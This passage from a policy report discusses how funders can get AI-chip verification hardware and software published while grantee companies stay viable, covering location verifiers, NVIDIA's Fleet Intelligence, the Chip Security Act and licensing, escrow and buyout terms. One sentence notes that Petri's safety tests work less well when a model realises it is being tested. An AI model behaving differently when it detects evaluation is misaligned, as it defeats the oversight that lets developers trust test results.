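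If it is right, publishing a location verifier's files will help researchers more than a promise not to enforce patents. Such a promise matters more to companies that want to sell verifiers, but one from a small grantee may not help them much, because large chipmakers probably own most of the patents that could block sales.

### What a release leaves undone

Sharing code does little to increase use if the code doesn't run. Trisovic and colleagues (2022) downloaded more than 9,000 programs in the statistical language R that researchers had deposited in Harvard's public data repository. On the first attempt, 74% crashed. Automatic fixes for common problems, such as file paths that existed only on the author's computer, reduced the failure rate to 56%.

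Researchers may need more than working code. The AI Security Institute acknowledges that Inspect is only part of what a serious evaluation requires. Researchers also need a safe place to run untrusted code, a way to track and control their use of commercial models, and computers to host open ones. The institute found that most teams build all this from scratch and rarely document it. Its Engineering Playbook describes how its own staff do it and links to the code where there is any. The Playbook came out on 18 June 2026, more than two years after Inspect, so early adopters had to work much of this out for themselves.

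Outside researchers need computing resources as well as documentation to use shared code. Every Petri test uses an auditor model, a judge model and the model under test, and someone has to pay for all three. Using a location verifier costs more because outsiders also need servers and at least one AI chip. A funder could give outside researchers remote access to a few suitable chips, which would be much cheaper than buying chips for each team.

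Open tools also go out of date. Petri's tests work less well when a model realises it is being tested, and newer models may notice signs of a test that older ones missed. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), released three months after the original, added 70 scenarios and new ways to make the tests realistic. In May the third version added a tool called Dish, which runs tests with the same instructions and surrounding software that a model has in real use. Someone who downloaded Petri in October 2025 and never updated it would have a noticeably worse tool by the following summer. A location verifier would also go out of date as chipmakers change their firmware and smugglers find new ways to evade it.

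Some science funders pay for this kind of work separately. The Chan Zuckerberg Initiative's programme for essential open-source software funded maintenance, documentation and community work for tools that biologists already used. The US National Science Foundation has offered up to $300,000 to plan an organisation around an existing open-source product and up to $1.5 million to establish one, but not to develop the product. The Sloan Foundation supports open research tools for similar reasons.

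These programmes mostly choose tools that already have users, which is sensible because few released tools need permanent staff. But this leaves tools without funding between the end of the original grant and the point at which they are popular enough to qualify. Safety funders could cover this period with a small follow-on grant, paid only if the grantee had published on time and someone outside the project had started to use the tool.

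### From genes to chip designs

Firmware, test programs and RTL are the parts of a hardware project most like Inspect, so evidence from software should apply to them fairly well. It applies much less well to a finished chip or a secure enclosure, which are more like the engineered mice because users need the physical object. DuPont's agreements helped academics because laboratories already had the mice and could then share them more freely. An outsider with the drawings of an enclosure still has to find someone to make it.

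Hardware can also take more time and money to develop than the diagnostic tests Williams studied. Those tests are the best evidence that open access leads to products as well as papers, but a laboratory could sometimes develop one within weeks or months of a discovery. OpenTitan took 33 months to get from frozen RTL to the first laptops. When development is that slow and expensive, free access to the design removes a smaller share of the total cost, so it will probably have a smaller effect on the number of products.

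Percentages can also make the benefit sound bigger than it is when few people would use the work. If restrictions reduce follow-on work by 20% to 30%, removing them increases it by 25% to 43%. That increase would mean a lot more research on a gene that hundreds of laboratories might study. But if only three teams in the world would have worked with a closed enclosure design, opening it would bring in about one more. Most genes in Williams's data had no publications from 2001 to 2009, even though most had never been under Celera's restrictions.

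None of the four studies measured whether a company would have created the work without the prospect of exclusive rights. A grant can partly replace that prospect by paying the company in advance. Williams suggested a similar arrangement for Celera, in which it would receive a lump sum for putting its genes in the public domain. To work, such a payment has to cover what the company gives up by publishing, which for a company that sells enclosures might be much more than the cost of the funded project.

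## What do companies need to keep private?

What a company gives up by publishing depends on how it makes money. Funders of verification hardware deal with chipmakers, AI developers, and start-ups that build enclosures or location checks, and each has different secrets. For example, publishing the design of a location verifier wouldn't hurt an AI developer, but the start-up that designed it might lose its only asset.

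### Chipmakers

A chipmaker guards its chip designs and most of its firmware because rivals could learn from them, and its signing keys because anyone who has them can pass off their own code as the company's. In February 2022, hackers stole source code and other internal files from NVIDIA and leaked two of its old code-signing certificates. Criminals soon used the certificates to make malware look like NVIDIA software. The loss of the source code had no visible effect on NVIDIA's sales, which grew enormously over the next few years. This is only weak evidence that the code was safe to publish, because a rival that builds a product from stolen code risks a lawsuit, and a permissive licence would remove that risk.

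Petrie and Aarne name proprietary IP as one obstacle to building a flexHEG into the AI chip itself. That would be the most secure place for it, since signals that never leave the chip are hard to tamper with, but it would require a lot of help from the chipmaker. They estimate that it might take one to four years to change all the leading chip designs, and another 2.7 to 3.9 years for the new chips to make the old ones useless for the most advanced AI development. This work can't start until the chipmaker agrees to it, so a long dispute over IP would delay the whole process. As a compromise, they suggest giving the guarantee processor its own block on the chip, which the company could open to outside auditors while keeping the rest closed.

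Adding a device to existing chips avoids only some of this. For example, NVIDIA lets other companies' devices read an AI chip's memory directly, which would be a convenient way for a guarantee processor to monitor the chip. But NVIDIA's current confidential-computing mode, which protects data while the chip is working on it, blocks this access. A start-up that built the device would need NVIDIA to change the mode before the device could check protected work.

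### AI developers

AI developers guard their trained models and training methods. They don't sell verification hardware, so they have no commercial reason to keep its design secret. They need a device like the flexHEG, which is meant to prove that they followed a rule without revealing anything else. Petrie and Aarne want the device to check such rules automatically so that no auditor has to see the model.

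An open design helps here because the developer's own engineers can find out what the device records and transmits. Even routine operating data can be sensitive. A competitor who saw a log of 20,000 chips running at full power for 60 days would know that somebody had probably just finished a training run of nearly 29 million chip-hours. The developer would therefore also want to know who receives the log and how long they keep it, which the device's published code cannot show.

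### Start-ups

A small company may have no factory, few customers and no brand, so investors have to judge it largely by its designs. David Hsu and Rosemarie Ziedonis studied 370 venture-backed American semiconductor start-ups and found that doubling a company's stock of patent applications was associated with a valuation about 28% higher. Investors seem to look at patents, though better companies may simply file more of them.

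A company that applies for patents before it publishes can still keep them, but it gives up secrecy, which many companies value more. In 1994, Wesley Cohen, Richard Nelson and John Walsh surveyed nearly 1,500 American industrial laboratories about how well each kind of protection had worked for their new products. On average, the laboratories reported that secrecy had been effective for 51% of products, being first to market for 53%, and patents for 35%. Publishing weakens both secrecy and the head start from being first, because competitors can start from the finished files.

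How much a company needs to keep private depends on its product. A start-up that verifies chip locations can't own the basic idea, since Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reported in 2025 that people had already demonstrated it on NVIDIA's H100 chips. Its advantage is more likely to come from servers in the right places, a long record of response times, and experience with people who try to cheat. It could publish its code and keep all of these. A start-up that makes enclosures has more to lose by publishing its drawings, because they may contain most of what it knows.

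The flexHEG awards included both sorts of work. TamperSec received general support, while the Survival and Flourishing Fund listed Earendil's two awards under a "Security Layers Project" and a "Standards Infrastructure Project". Judging only by the names, Earendil would have had good reason to publish the standards work, because a standard is worth little until other companies use it. The fund did not publish how either company planned to make money.

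### Who profits from an invention?

In *Profiting from Technological Innovation* (1986), the economist David Teece tried to explain why inventors so often lose out to imitators. He thought the outcome depended mainly on how easy the invention was to copy and on who owned the "complementary assets" needed to sell it, such as factories, distribution and a service network. An inventor whose product is hard to copy has time to buy or rent these assets, but otherwise whoever already has them will usually make most of the money.

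One of Teece's examples is the CT scanner, which the British company EMI began selling in the United States in 1973. The scanner was a brilliant invention, but hospitals also needed training, support and repairs, and EMI had little experience of selling medical equipment. General Electric already sold X-ray machines to hospitals and had the staff to service them, and it soon brought out its own scanner. EMI lost the lead within six years and left the business two years later.

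A start-up with a location verifier seems to be in a position much like EMI's. To sell its product widely, it needs access to the key inside each chip, a list of approved firmware, and the trust of data-centre operators. NVIDIA has all of these for its own chips. Other competitors already have customers. GeoComply, for example, checks users' locations for Amazon Prime Video, FanDuel and the BBC, and is one of the firms lobbying for a chip-tracking law.

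Keeping the code secret would stop a competitor from copying it, but NVIDIA has enough engineers to write its own version and has already done so. By publishing, the start-up is therefore giving up a profit that it might not have made anyway.

Enclosures are different because NVIDIA doesn't obviously own the assets they need. Teece pointed out that secrecy only works if a company can sell its product without revealing how it works. A determined competitor can buy an enclosure and cut it open, but would still have to learn how to make thousands of them without too many failures or false alarms. A company that has already learned this could publish its drawings and keep its lead for some time, while one that has only built three prototypes by hand has no such lead and therefore has the most to fear from an early release.

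Teece's account covers who gets the profit, but not whether publication might enlarge the market so much that the inventor earns more from a smaller share.

### When openness pays a start-up

In a hypothetical example, a start-up that keeps its verifier closed has a 10% chance of making $10 million and otherwise makes nothing, so its expected profit is $1 million. If it publishes the verifier, competitors will copy it and success will bring only $4 million, but a funder will give the start-up $500,000 whether or not it succeeds. If p is its chance of success after publishing, its expected profit is $4 million × p + $500,000. This equals $1 million when p is 12.5%, so publishing is more profitable if it raises the chance of success from 10% to more than 12.5%.

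An increase of 2.5 percentage points means openness has to prevent one failure among every forty such start-ups. That seems achievable if some buyers refuse to install security equipment they can't inspect, but nobody has measured how often they refuse. The 2.5-point figure would also change a good deal if the other numbers did.

| Change to the example | Chance of success needed for openness to pay |
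|---|---|
| None | 12.5% |
| No grant | 25% |
| Half the grant goes on documentation and tests that the company would otherwise have skipped | 18.75% |
| Success when open brings $2 million | 25% |
| Success when open brings $5 million | 10% |
| The closed version has a 20% chance of success | 37.5% |
| The closed version has a 5% chance of success | Any |

The last two rows show that a fixed grant attracts the companies with the worst prospects. The start-up with a 5% chance can expect $500,000 from staying closed, which is no more than the grant, so it would accept even if publication ruined its business. The start-up with a 20% chance would probably refuse.

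In the example, the grant replaces money the company would otherwise have had to find. Suppose the alternative was raising the $500,000 from investors. If a closed company had an expected profit of $1 million, investors would need half the shares just to break even on average, leaving the founders with an expected $500,000. With the grant, the founders keep all the shares, and their expected profit from an open product reaches $500,000 at the same 12.5%. Real investors want to do better than break even, so a non-dilutive grant is worth somewhat more to founders than its face value.

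It is less helpful if the company needs investors later. Venture investors expect most of their companies to fail, so they need the few successes to be very large. If a start-up has published its main design and now needs $5 million for a production line, it may find that nobody will invest that much for a chance at $4 million.

### Why companies publish without a grant

Large companies often publish code without being asked, usually because they make their money from something else. In May 2022 NVIDIA released the source code of its Linux kernel driver, which connects its chips to the operating system, under both the MIT licence and the GPL. This made it easier for Linux distributors to package the driver and for customers to track down faults. The driver is useless without an NVIDIA chip, so the release gave competitors little to sell. NVIDIA kept the chip's firmware closed, along with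 much of the software used to write programs for the chip.

Other firms publish to share maintenance, as Google did with OpenTitan, or to turn their own design into a standard. A company can set the standard and still lose the profits to others. When IBM launched its personal computer in 1981, it printed the source code of the start-up firmware in a manual anyone could buy. IBM kept the copyright, but engineers at Compaq and elsewhere wrote compatible firmware without copying it. IBM's design became the industry standard, but Microsoft and Intel profited most because every compatible computer needed their closed parts.

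The experience of Microsoft and Intel suggests that a start-up would do best to publish whatever other people must adopt, and keep for itself something that every adopter needs and would find hard to make. For a location verifier, the part it keeps might be the network of servers. A funder should watch for this, because it could bring back the dependence on a single supplier that the funder wanted to avoid.

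### NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence

NVIDIA's location tool follows the same pattern. According to a Reuters story in The Star, NVIDIA confirmed in December 2025 that it had built the tool and had been demonstrating it privately. The tool would use response times to indicate which country a chip was in, about as accurately as other internet-based location services.

NVIDIA then published a preview that described the software mainly as a way to monitor power use, temperature and faults across many chips. Customers could choose whether to install it. NVIDIA planned to open-source the agent, the part that runs on customers' machines, to provide "transparency and auditability". It also wrote that its chips had no hardware tracking, kill switches or backdoors. NVIDIA had reason to stress this because China's cybersecurity regulator had already called it in for questioning about backdoors.

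NVIDIA made the software generally available in May 2026 under the name Fleet Intelligence. It is free to owners, operators and cloud tenants of NVIDIA's data-centre chips. NVIDIA again said it had open-sourced the agent to make it auditable.

Besides monitoring faults, the service checks that nobody has tampered with the chips. The agent requests measurements of a chip's firmware and configuration, which the chip signs with a certificate that depends on NVIDIA's root of trust. The agent sends the signed measurements to NVIDIA's attestation service, which compares them with reference measurements that NVIDIA creates whenever it builds the firmware. The attestation service returns a pass or a fail. This check runs daily, or whenever the customer requests it.

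Outsiders can therefore check one end of the system but not the other.

| Question | Can an outsider check? |
|---|---|
| What data does the agent collect? | Yes, by reading the code or saving sample output to a file |
| Can the agent change a chip's settings? | Mostly, by reading the code |
| Is the chip running firmware that NVIDIA approved? | Only by trusting NVIDIA's certificates and reference measurements |
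| Does the approved firmware have hidden functions? | No, because NVIDIA doesn't publish its source code |
| How does NVIDIA turn delays into a location, and how often is it wrong? | No, because this happens in NVIDIA's cloud |
| Has a customer left some chips out? | No, this takes sales records and visits to the site |

An outsider who wrote a new verification service would still need NVIDIA's reference measurements, because nobody else can calculate them while the firmware is closed. Passing verification therefore means only that the chip matches what NVIDIA expects. That is enough for a customer who trusts NVIDIA and wants to know whether somebody has altered a server, but it would not persuade the Chinese government that the firmware is harmless.

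Because the agent is open source, NVIDIA's customers can see what it would send before they install it. NVIDIA has opened only the software around the managed service, but Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, describes the service itself as available as an open-source project. A funder that counted open-source releases could likewise credit a grantee with more openness than it has provided.

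Attestation is also limited to NVIDIA's Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. The service can monitor the older Hopper chips, including the H100 and H200, but it can't verify their integrity. Smugglers have taken H100s to China, where vendors have sold them openly at a market in Shenzhen.

On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA announced that it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use a tool called Fleet Intelligence. Neoclouds are companies whose main business is renting out AI chips. They will use the tool to show American export officials which chips they have and where. NVIDIA reported that the tool already covered more than 100,000 chips, which is a small fraction of what the company has sold.

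NVIDIA has not disclosed any penalties for neoclouds that fail to comply, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. It also hasn't given a timetable or explained how it will verify locations during audits, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). Smugglers won't install the software, so the rule will work only if NVIDIA follows up on chips it sold that never report. NVIDIA does plan to keep inspecting customers' sites.

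A start-up now faces the situation Teece described, because its potential customers can get a free location tool from the company that made their chips, and some of them have to use it.

### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon require something similar by law. The Chip Security Act, which members of both parties introduced in May 2025, aims to stop AI chips from reaching China through other countries. A House committee approved it by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, and by early December it was close to becoming law. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to put it in the annual defence bill. He was the last leader whose agreement was needed, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress has passed that bill every year for half a century.

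The Act would direct the Commerce Department to require a mechanism for tracking the location of exported AI chips or monitoring inventories of them. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* reported that chipmakers would also have to notify the government if they suspected that chips had reached a prohibited user. The mechanism doesn't have to be technical. In its estimate for the March version, the Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) listed on-site audits and legal attestations as possibilities alongside location trackers. (A legal attestation is a signed statement from a company, not from a chip.)

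The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, opposed the bill in March and called its requirements unproven and potentially unworkable. But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who sponsors the bill, told MIT Technology Review that NVIDIA's representatives had privately assured him the company could track its chips, though never in writing, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026). NVIDIA did not comment. The company has now told some customers to use its own location tool for government audits, which would make it hard for NVIDIA to argue that the whole idea is unworkable.

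### How a mandate would change demand

A law would make operators willing to pay more for verification. Petrie and Aarne guess that AI developers would normally regard a 1% to 2% increase in data-centre costs as a significant burden, but that the threshold might be 5% if regulations required the equipment. For 100,000 chips at $30,000 each, 1% to 2% of the chip cost is $30 million to $60 million, and 5% is $150 million. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, which sells NVIDIA systems in Malaysia, told Martin that the company would adopt Fleet Intelligence if this helped its customers get approval to buy chips.

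Start-ups would not necessarily get the money. NVIDIA's free Fleet Intelligence software monitors inventories, so it could well satisfy the Act. If it does, start-ups would have little to sell to NVIDIA's customers. They might do better selling to AMD and smaller chipmakers, which would have to meet the same requirement without NVIDIA's software. These chipmakers could also share an open verifier, much as the founders of Caliptra share a root of trust.

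The details of the rules will therefore matter more to start-ups than the law itself. Start-ups will have a market if the Commerce Department requires a check by somebody other than the seller, but demand for independent verifiers may disappear if it accepts a chipmaker's own tool. In the earlier example, a rule that doubled the closed company's chance of success to 20% would also raise the chance needed to make openness worthwhile to 37.5%. Regulation may thus make companies less willing to accept funders' terms for open designs, unless the rules also require published methods.

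The industry disagrees about whether tracking would help or hurt sales of American chips. ITI (2025), a technology trade association, warned that Chinese chipmakers would advertise their products as "tracking-free". Six companies that track shipments of sensitive technology, and would gain business from a tracking mandate, argued the opposite in a letter to Congress. They predicted faster export approvals and larger deals (Perlo, 2026). ITI's concern is plausible for buyers who worry about American surveillance. It also gives chipmakers a commercial reason to support an open verifier, because they could show those buyers exactly what it collects.

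None of this would create much demand for secure enclosures. The Act would only help officials locate chips, and a company can comply without protecting the inside of the chip. Foster plans to propose a stricter law next year that would require advanced chips to verify a licence before operating. The owner of an unlicensed chip would then have a strong reason to break into it, and chipmakers would have a reason to buy better protection.

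### What a grantee has no right to publish

Even a company that wants to publish everything usually can't, because its product uses other people's parts. The foundry's process kit is the clearest example, but prototypes made from ordinary components have the same problem.

Many hardware wallets, small devices that store the keys to cryptocurrency, contain a security chip. Makers of these chips often share full documentation only under a non-disclosure agreement. Ledger, a French wallet company, has said that its agreement with its chip supplier prevents it from publishing all its firmware. Its Czech competitor Trezor wanted open firmware, so for its 2023 model it chose a security chip that didn't require such an agreement. The enclosure company faces the same choice when it picks a microcontroller. If it learns the funder's terms only after choosing, it may have to redesign the board.

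Access to a service can be as restrictive as a licence. NVIDIA publishes a program under Apache 2.0 that lets customers query Fleet Intelligence from their own software. Anyone may copy and change the program, but it does nothing useful without a key to NVIDIA's hosted service. A grantee that built its verifier on this program could publish all of its own code and still be unable to promise that the verifier would work for anyone else, or even next year. New firmware for an existing AI chip has a similar dependency, because it won't run until the chipmaker signs it.

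Some restrictions come from earlier deals. A company that has sold an exclusive licence to its enclosure patent can't give the public the same rights. If a university helped with the research, it may own part of the code. An operator that let the company test a verifier in its data centre may have required the company to keep the measurements confidential, since they show how many chips the operator has and how busy they are.

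A grant can't override any of these agreements. If a company promises to release "all intellectual property" without checking them first, it may be in breach on the day it signs. Going through the parts list with the funder beforehand would take a few days and show which parts the company could replace with open ones and what that would cost. Where there is no open substitute, the company can still publish its own code, the exact model numbers of the closed parts, and the tests the finished device must pass. Another team could then buy the same parts and build a working copy, or replace one and use the tests to check whether the device still works.

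## Which funding terms combine publication with a viable business?

Once a company has identified the parts that belong to other people, it still has to agree with the funder on terms for its own. A grant can require the company to open-source some parts, let it open-source them later, pay it extra to do so, or let it keep them closed as long as access is guaranteed another way. Hardly anyone has tested these terms on AI safety hardware, so most of the evidence comes from software, spacecraft processors and vaccines.

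### Opening only the funded part

ARIA lets grantees keep their background IP and offered suppliers similar terms. ARIA's *Request for Proposal* (2026) sought a partner to build and run the Arena, its competition for AI agents, for about £10 million over three years. The partner would release its new code under MIT or Apache 2.0, keep its existing tools, and give ARIA the rights needed to operate the Arena. ARIA called these terms a starting point and was willing to consider others.

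Because only ARIA gets rights to the old tools, other people won't be able to use the new code if it runs only on the partner's closed platform. The enclosure company could similarly publish location firmware that won't start without its closed tamper-detection library. A funder can prevent this by requiring the published part to build and pass its tests without any background IP, or by making the company license whatever background IP users need.

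The company might also claim later that it had its best new idea before the grant. To avoid a dispute, it can give the funder a cryptographic hash (a short fingerprint) of every existing design file on the day the grant starts. The hashes reveal nothing about the designs, but they let the company prove which files it already had.

Teams that want to combine their parts also need rights to each other's background IP. Impala's *Lightcone Infrastructure Inc* describes a workshop for eight funded flexHEG teams whose preparations included setting shared IP terms. No published evidence shows whether such terms made the teams' parts easier to combine.

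### Opening the interface and the security-critical block

The funder could instead ask the company to publish the parts that matter most for trust and compatibility, regardless of who paid for them. Other companies could then connect to the device, and outsiders could inspect its most sensitive circuits. The company could keep its manufacturing methods private, along with everything that affects only speed or cost.

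The contract has to define "security-critical", which is difficult. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists keys fused into the chip at manufacture, a start-up check on signed firmware, and attestation among the security functions of NVIDIA's H100. A company could publish the start-up check and argue that the key storage was a separate block. A better contract would define the security-critical block by what it can do, for example as every circuit or program that can read a secret key, change a measurement or skip a check.

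Caliptra is the best evidence that splitting a design into an open core and closed surrounding parts can work commercially, because chipmakers have adopted the core and other firms sell the parts around it. But Caliptra's founders chose the split themselves. A funder that imposed one might put the boundary in the wrong place. If a closed part could access the keys on its own, inspecting the open part would be nearly pointless.

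### A reciprocal licence with paid exceptions

A company can publish its design under a strongly reciprocal licence and sell a different licence to anyone who doesn't want to publish their own product. The database company MySQL did this with software, and Sun Microsystems bought it for about $1 billion in 2008.

The LEON processors, which began at the European Space Agency in 1997, are a good hardware precedent too. Gaisler Research, a Swedish company, later published the LEON3 design under the GPL and sold commercial licences to firms that wanted to keep their chips closed. The business lasted, and Aeroflex bought it in 2008. However, Gaisler never included the fault-tolerant version, which spacecraft needed to survive radiation, in the open release. Its success therefore doesn't show that a company can support itself only by selling exceptions to the GPL.

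A company that sells exceptions to a reciprocal licence must own all the copyright or have permission to relicense the work, so outside contributors have to sign an agreement before it can accept their changes. The funder must also allow a reciprocal licence. The Survival and Flourishing Fund and ARIA ask for MIT and Apache 2.0, which already permit closed products, so nobody would pay for an exception.

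For a guarantee processor, the strong CERN licence would lead nearly every chipmaker to buy an exception, because few could publish their foundry's files. That would help the company, but few could make the chip under the open licence alone. A chipmaker that bought an exception could also change the design without publishing its changes, which would defeat the purpose of publishing a design for inspection. The funder could fix the price of exceptions in advance and require buyers to publish any change to the security-critical files, although some buyers would then see little point in paying.

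### Release after a fixed delay

Delaying the open-source license gives the company a head start over competitors while letting reviewers start work at once. Under the Business Source License, which the database company MariaDB introduced in 2016, anyone can read and modify the code immediately but needs permission to use it in production. Each version becomes open source on a set date, at most four years after its release.

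The makers of Ghostscript, a program that processes documents for printing, used a similar arrangement for over a decade. They sold commercial licences for the current version and released older ones under the GPL. In 2006 they began releasing the current version under the GPL too. Ghostscript shows that a company can survive with delayed release, but Ghostscript users could manage with an old version much more easily than users of an AI chip could.

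Petrie and Aarne expect new chips to make old ones useless for the most advanced AI within four years, so a four-year delay could hold back a verifier until just after the chips it supports become obsolete for that use. A one-year delay would be more sensible for firmware, and RTL should still be published before manufacture.

The release date should also be a calendar date, because if the delay runs from the first commercial sale, a company that sells nothing never has to publish. The grant will be spent long before the release date, so the funder should get the files and a signed licence in advance and have a third party publish them.

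### Prizes paid on release

ARIA plans to let competitors in the Arena see their results before deciding whether to publish. It describes the Arena as a physical space in the UK where AI agents will run organisations in a small economy, trading, making payments, operating machines and selling real products. Some teams will try to run successful organisations, and others will be rewarded for finding weaknesses.

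Under ARIA's *Scaling Trust Call for proposals* (2026), competitors own their agents' weights and strategies and can keep them private during a season, but they must open-source their winning agents to claim prize money. The initial prize pool is £8 million, with £250,000 each quarter split equally among the active challenges and a £1 million grand prize each season.

A prize that requires publication is attractive to a company because it risks nothing by entering, since it can decline the money if its agent is worth more than the prize. But the funder is therefore most likely to lose the entries it most wants. This happened in the 2024 contest run by ARC Prize, a foundation that tests AI systems on puzzles. The MindsAI team had the top score of 55.5% but chose not to publish its method, so the first prize went to a team that scored 53.5%. The funder still got an open method nearly as good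 as the best closed one, which seems a decent result for the money.

The foundation has kept this kind of rule. In a preview contest for its newer ARC-AGI-3 test, ARC Prize let entrants submit closed methods but required winners to open them. ARC Prize (2026) offers $2 million this year and expects leading participants who are eligible for a prize to open-source their solutions. It has also added prizes during the contest. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Milestone Prize #1* (2026) announced the first, $37,500 for the leading open-source solutions at that stage. Other entrants can build on those solutions before the contest ends.

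The Arena's rule is untested because ARIA, which planned to launch the Arena in October 2026, now expects to open it in early 2027. ARIA will have to decide what a winning team must publish if its agent runs on a commercial model whose weights belong to someone else. A team that declines the prize may still not be able to keep its strategy secret, because ARIA wants transcripts of the challenges to become public eventually.

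Similar prizes could work for verification hardware. Longview Philanthropy was interested in contests where some teams build bandwidth limiters, which slow the theft of AI models by restricting outgoing data, and other teams try to break them. A funder could offer a prize for any limiter that survived and require the winner to publish it. Small companies would still need money to build their entries, so a prize works better alongside a grant than in place of one.

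Pearce proposes getting the money to develop open designs from investors. In his example, investors put up $100,000 to develop a design, and a funder promises to pay them $110,000 if it works. The funder pays nothing if the design fails, but the investors break even only if the chance of success is at least 91%. At 50%, the funder would have to promise $200,000. Few hardware prototypes are 91% likely to succeed, so funders would have to offer much more than Pearce suggests, and no one has tried the model.

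### Patent pledges

The next four arrangements let the company keep its design files private, at least while it stays in business. Under a patent pledge like the one ARIA required in some funding calls, the company gives up licence fees from its patents but keeps its know-how.

Patent pledges seem to help when patents are the barrier to entry. In 2005 IBM pledged 500 patents to open-source developers, and other firms added more. *Opening Up Intellectual Property Strategy* (Wen, Ceccagnoli and Forman, 2016) found that start-ups then released more open-source products in the markets those patents covered. These start-ups wrote their own software, so they didn't need IBM's files. A company building a tamper-responsive enclosure would need much more than permission to use the patents, including the design files.

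The wording of a patent pledge affects which companies can rely on it. In 2014 Tesla promised not to sue anyone who used its patents "in good faith", and later explained that this excluded companies that had enforced any intellectual property right against Tesla. A large chipmaker would be unlikely to give up enforcing its own patents in return for a start-up's pledge.

A pledge may also fail when the patents change hands. In 1994 National Semiconductor promised to license, for a single payment of $1,000, a method that lets network devices agree on a speed. A later owner, N-Data, demanded much more. In 2008 N-Data agreed to offer the original terms to settle a case brought by the US Federal Trade Commission. A funder should ask for an irrevocable licence to the public instead of a promise not to sue, and require the company to bind any buyer of the patents to that licence.

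### Fair licensing through a standards body

Companies that contribute patented methods to a technical standard usually promise to license them on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. Anyone can then implement the standard, and the companies still earn royalties.

Companies can disagree widely about what royalty is "fair". Motorola asked Microsoft for 2.25% of the price of products that used Motorola's Wi-Fi and video patents, and Microsoft estimated that this would come to over $4 billion a year. In 2013 a judge set the fair royalty at about $1.8 million a year. A start-up could not afford to litigate a case like that, either as the patent owner or as the company using the patents.

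A royalty-free promise is safer for a location protocol. Even a fair royalty is awkward for open-source software, since the developers can't count the copies or charge for them. A funder that accepts royalties should write the maximum rate into the grant agreement before anybody depends on the standard.

### The Gates Foundation's access terms

The Gates Foundation asks grantees for "global access". Grantees must share what they learn promptly and widely, and make the resulting products available at an affordable price to the people who most need them in developing countries. A company can meet these terms without publishing its manufacturing process, and can charge more in rich countries.

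The meningitis vaccine MenAfriVac shows how well this bargain can work. With $70 million from the foundation, the health organisation PATH and the World Health Organization looked for a manufacturer that would sell the vaccine to African countries for less than 50 cents a dose. The Serum Institute of India agreed and received the technology it needed. Since 2010 more than 300 million people have had the vaccine, and the type of meningitis it prevents has almost disappeared from the region. However, makers of AI verification hardware can't expect the enormous orders that the Serum Institute could.

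Companies with a better alternative may refuse such terms. CEPI, which funds vaccines against epidemic diseases, replaced its detailed access rules with looser ones in 2018 after drug companies objected.

An equivalent promise for the enclosure company would be to sell to any chipmaker, regulator or public laboratory at no more than, say, 20% above cost. The funder would need the right to check the company's costs. The company would also have to license a second manufacturer if it couldn't fill its orders, because capping the price doesn't guarantee that buyers can get the product.

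### Source code in escrow

In an escrow arrangement, a third party holds the design files and releases them if the company fails or breaks its promises. Customers who depend on a small software supplier often ask for this. Usually only the customers get the files, so a funder would have to specify a public release and name the licence.

The best precedent is Qt, a toolkit for building graphical programs. In 1998 its developer, Trolltech, made an agreement with KDE, a free-software community that relied on Qt. The agreement allowed a foundation to release Qt under a very permissive licence if the company stopped publishing free versions for 12 months. It survived Trolltech's sale to Nokia in 2008 and Qt's sale to Digia in 2012, and the foundation has never had to use this right. The agreement may have deterred the owners from closing Qt, or they may never have wanted to close it.

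Escrow often fails because the files are incomplete or out of date. A hardware deposit needs the tests, the parts list and the manufacturing instructions, and someone should build a device from them every year. If the company goes bankrupt, a court may not enforce its promise to grant a licence later. American law better protects a licence that already exists, so the company should grant it on the first day and delay only its use.

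It is better to release the files if any owner stops selling or supporting the product for six months than to release them whenever the company is sold. A buyer would pay much less for a company whose designs became public on the day of the sale, and investors know this. Some buyers will also support the product better than the start-up could. The six-month condition still covers a chipmaker that buys the company to keep its verifier off the market.

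### Buying out the rights

A funder can avoid most of these conditions by buying the rights and giving them to the public, but it has to work out what they are worth. In *Patent Buyouts* (1998), Michael Kremer suggested using an auction. The government uses the bids for a patent to estimate its private value, then offers the inventor that value plus a markup, because an invention is usually worth more to the public than to its owner. If the inventor accepts, the government normally makes the patent free for everyone to use. In a few randomly chosen cases, the highest bidder gets the patent instead, which gives bidders a reason to bid what they think it is worth.

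If bidders valued a patent at $2 million and the markup were 50%, the government would offer $3 million. If the patent had a one-in-ten chance of actually being sold to a bidder, the public would get it nine times out of ten.

Kremer's auction remains essentially untested. An auction for a location verifier might attract only two or three serious bidders, and one of them might be a chipmaker that wanted to shelve the verifier. With so few bidders, the owner could ask a friend to bid high and push up the price. A patent leaves out much of what a manufacturer needs, so the funder would also have to buy the design files and some of the engineers' time.

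Simple negotiated buyouts have worked. In 1839 the French government bought the rights to the daguerreotype, an early kind of photograph, in exchange for lifetime pensions, and published the method. Photography spread quickly, but people in England still had to pay because Louis Daguerre had taken out a patent there a few days earlier. In 2002 the owners of Blender, a 3D graphics program, agreed to sell it for €100,000, a low price because its developer had already gone out of business. Supporters raised the money in seven weeks, and Blender has been free ever since.

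The price of a design depends heavily on when the funder buys it. In the earlier example, a closed start-up had a 10% chance of making $10 million. A funder could buy the designs of ten such companies early for about $1 million each, expecting about nine to fail, or wait and pay $10 million for the one that succeeds. The expected cost is the same. Waiting shows which design works, but buying early makes it available years sooner and gives small companies money when they need it. Since the funder wants verifiers in use within a few years, buying early is probably better for designs that already have a working prototype.

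### A non-profit research organisation

Another option is to fund a focused research organisation instead of a company. This is a temporary institution, usually a non-profit, with its own engineers and one technical goal. It can publish everything because it has no investors to repay, and companies can then sell products based on its work.

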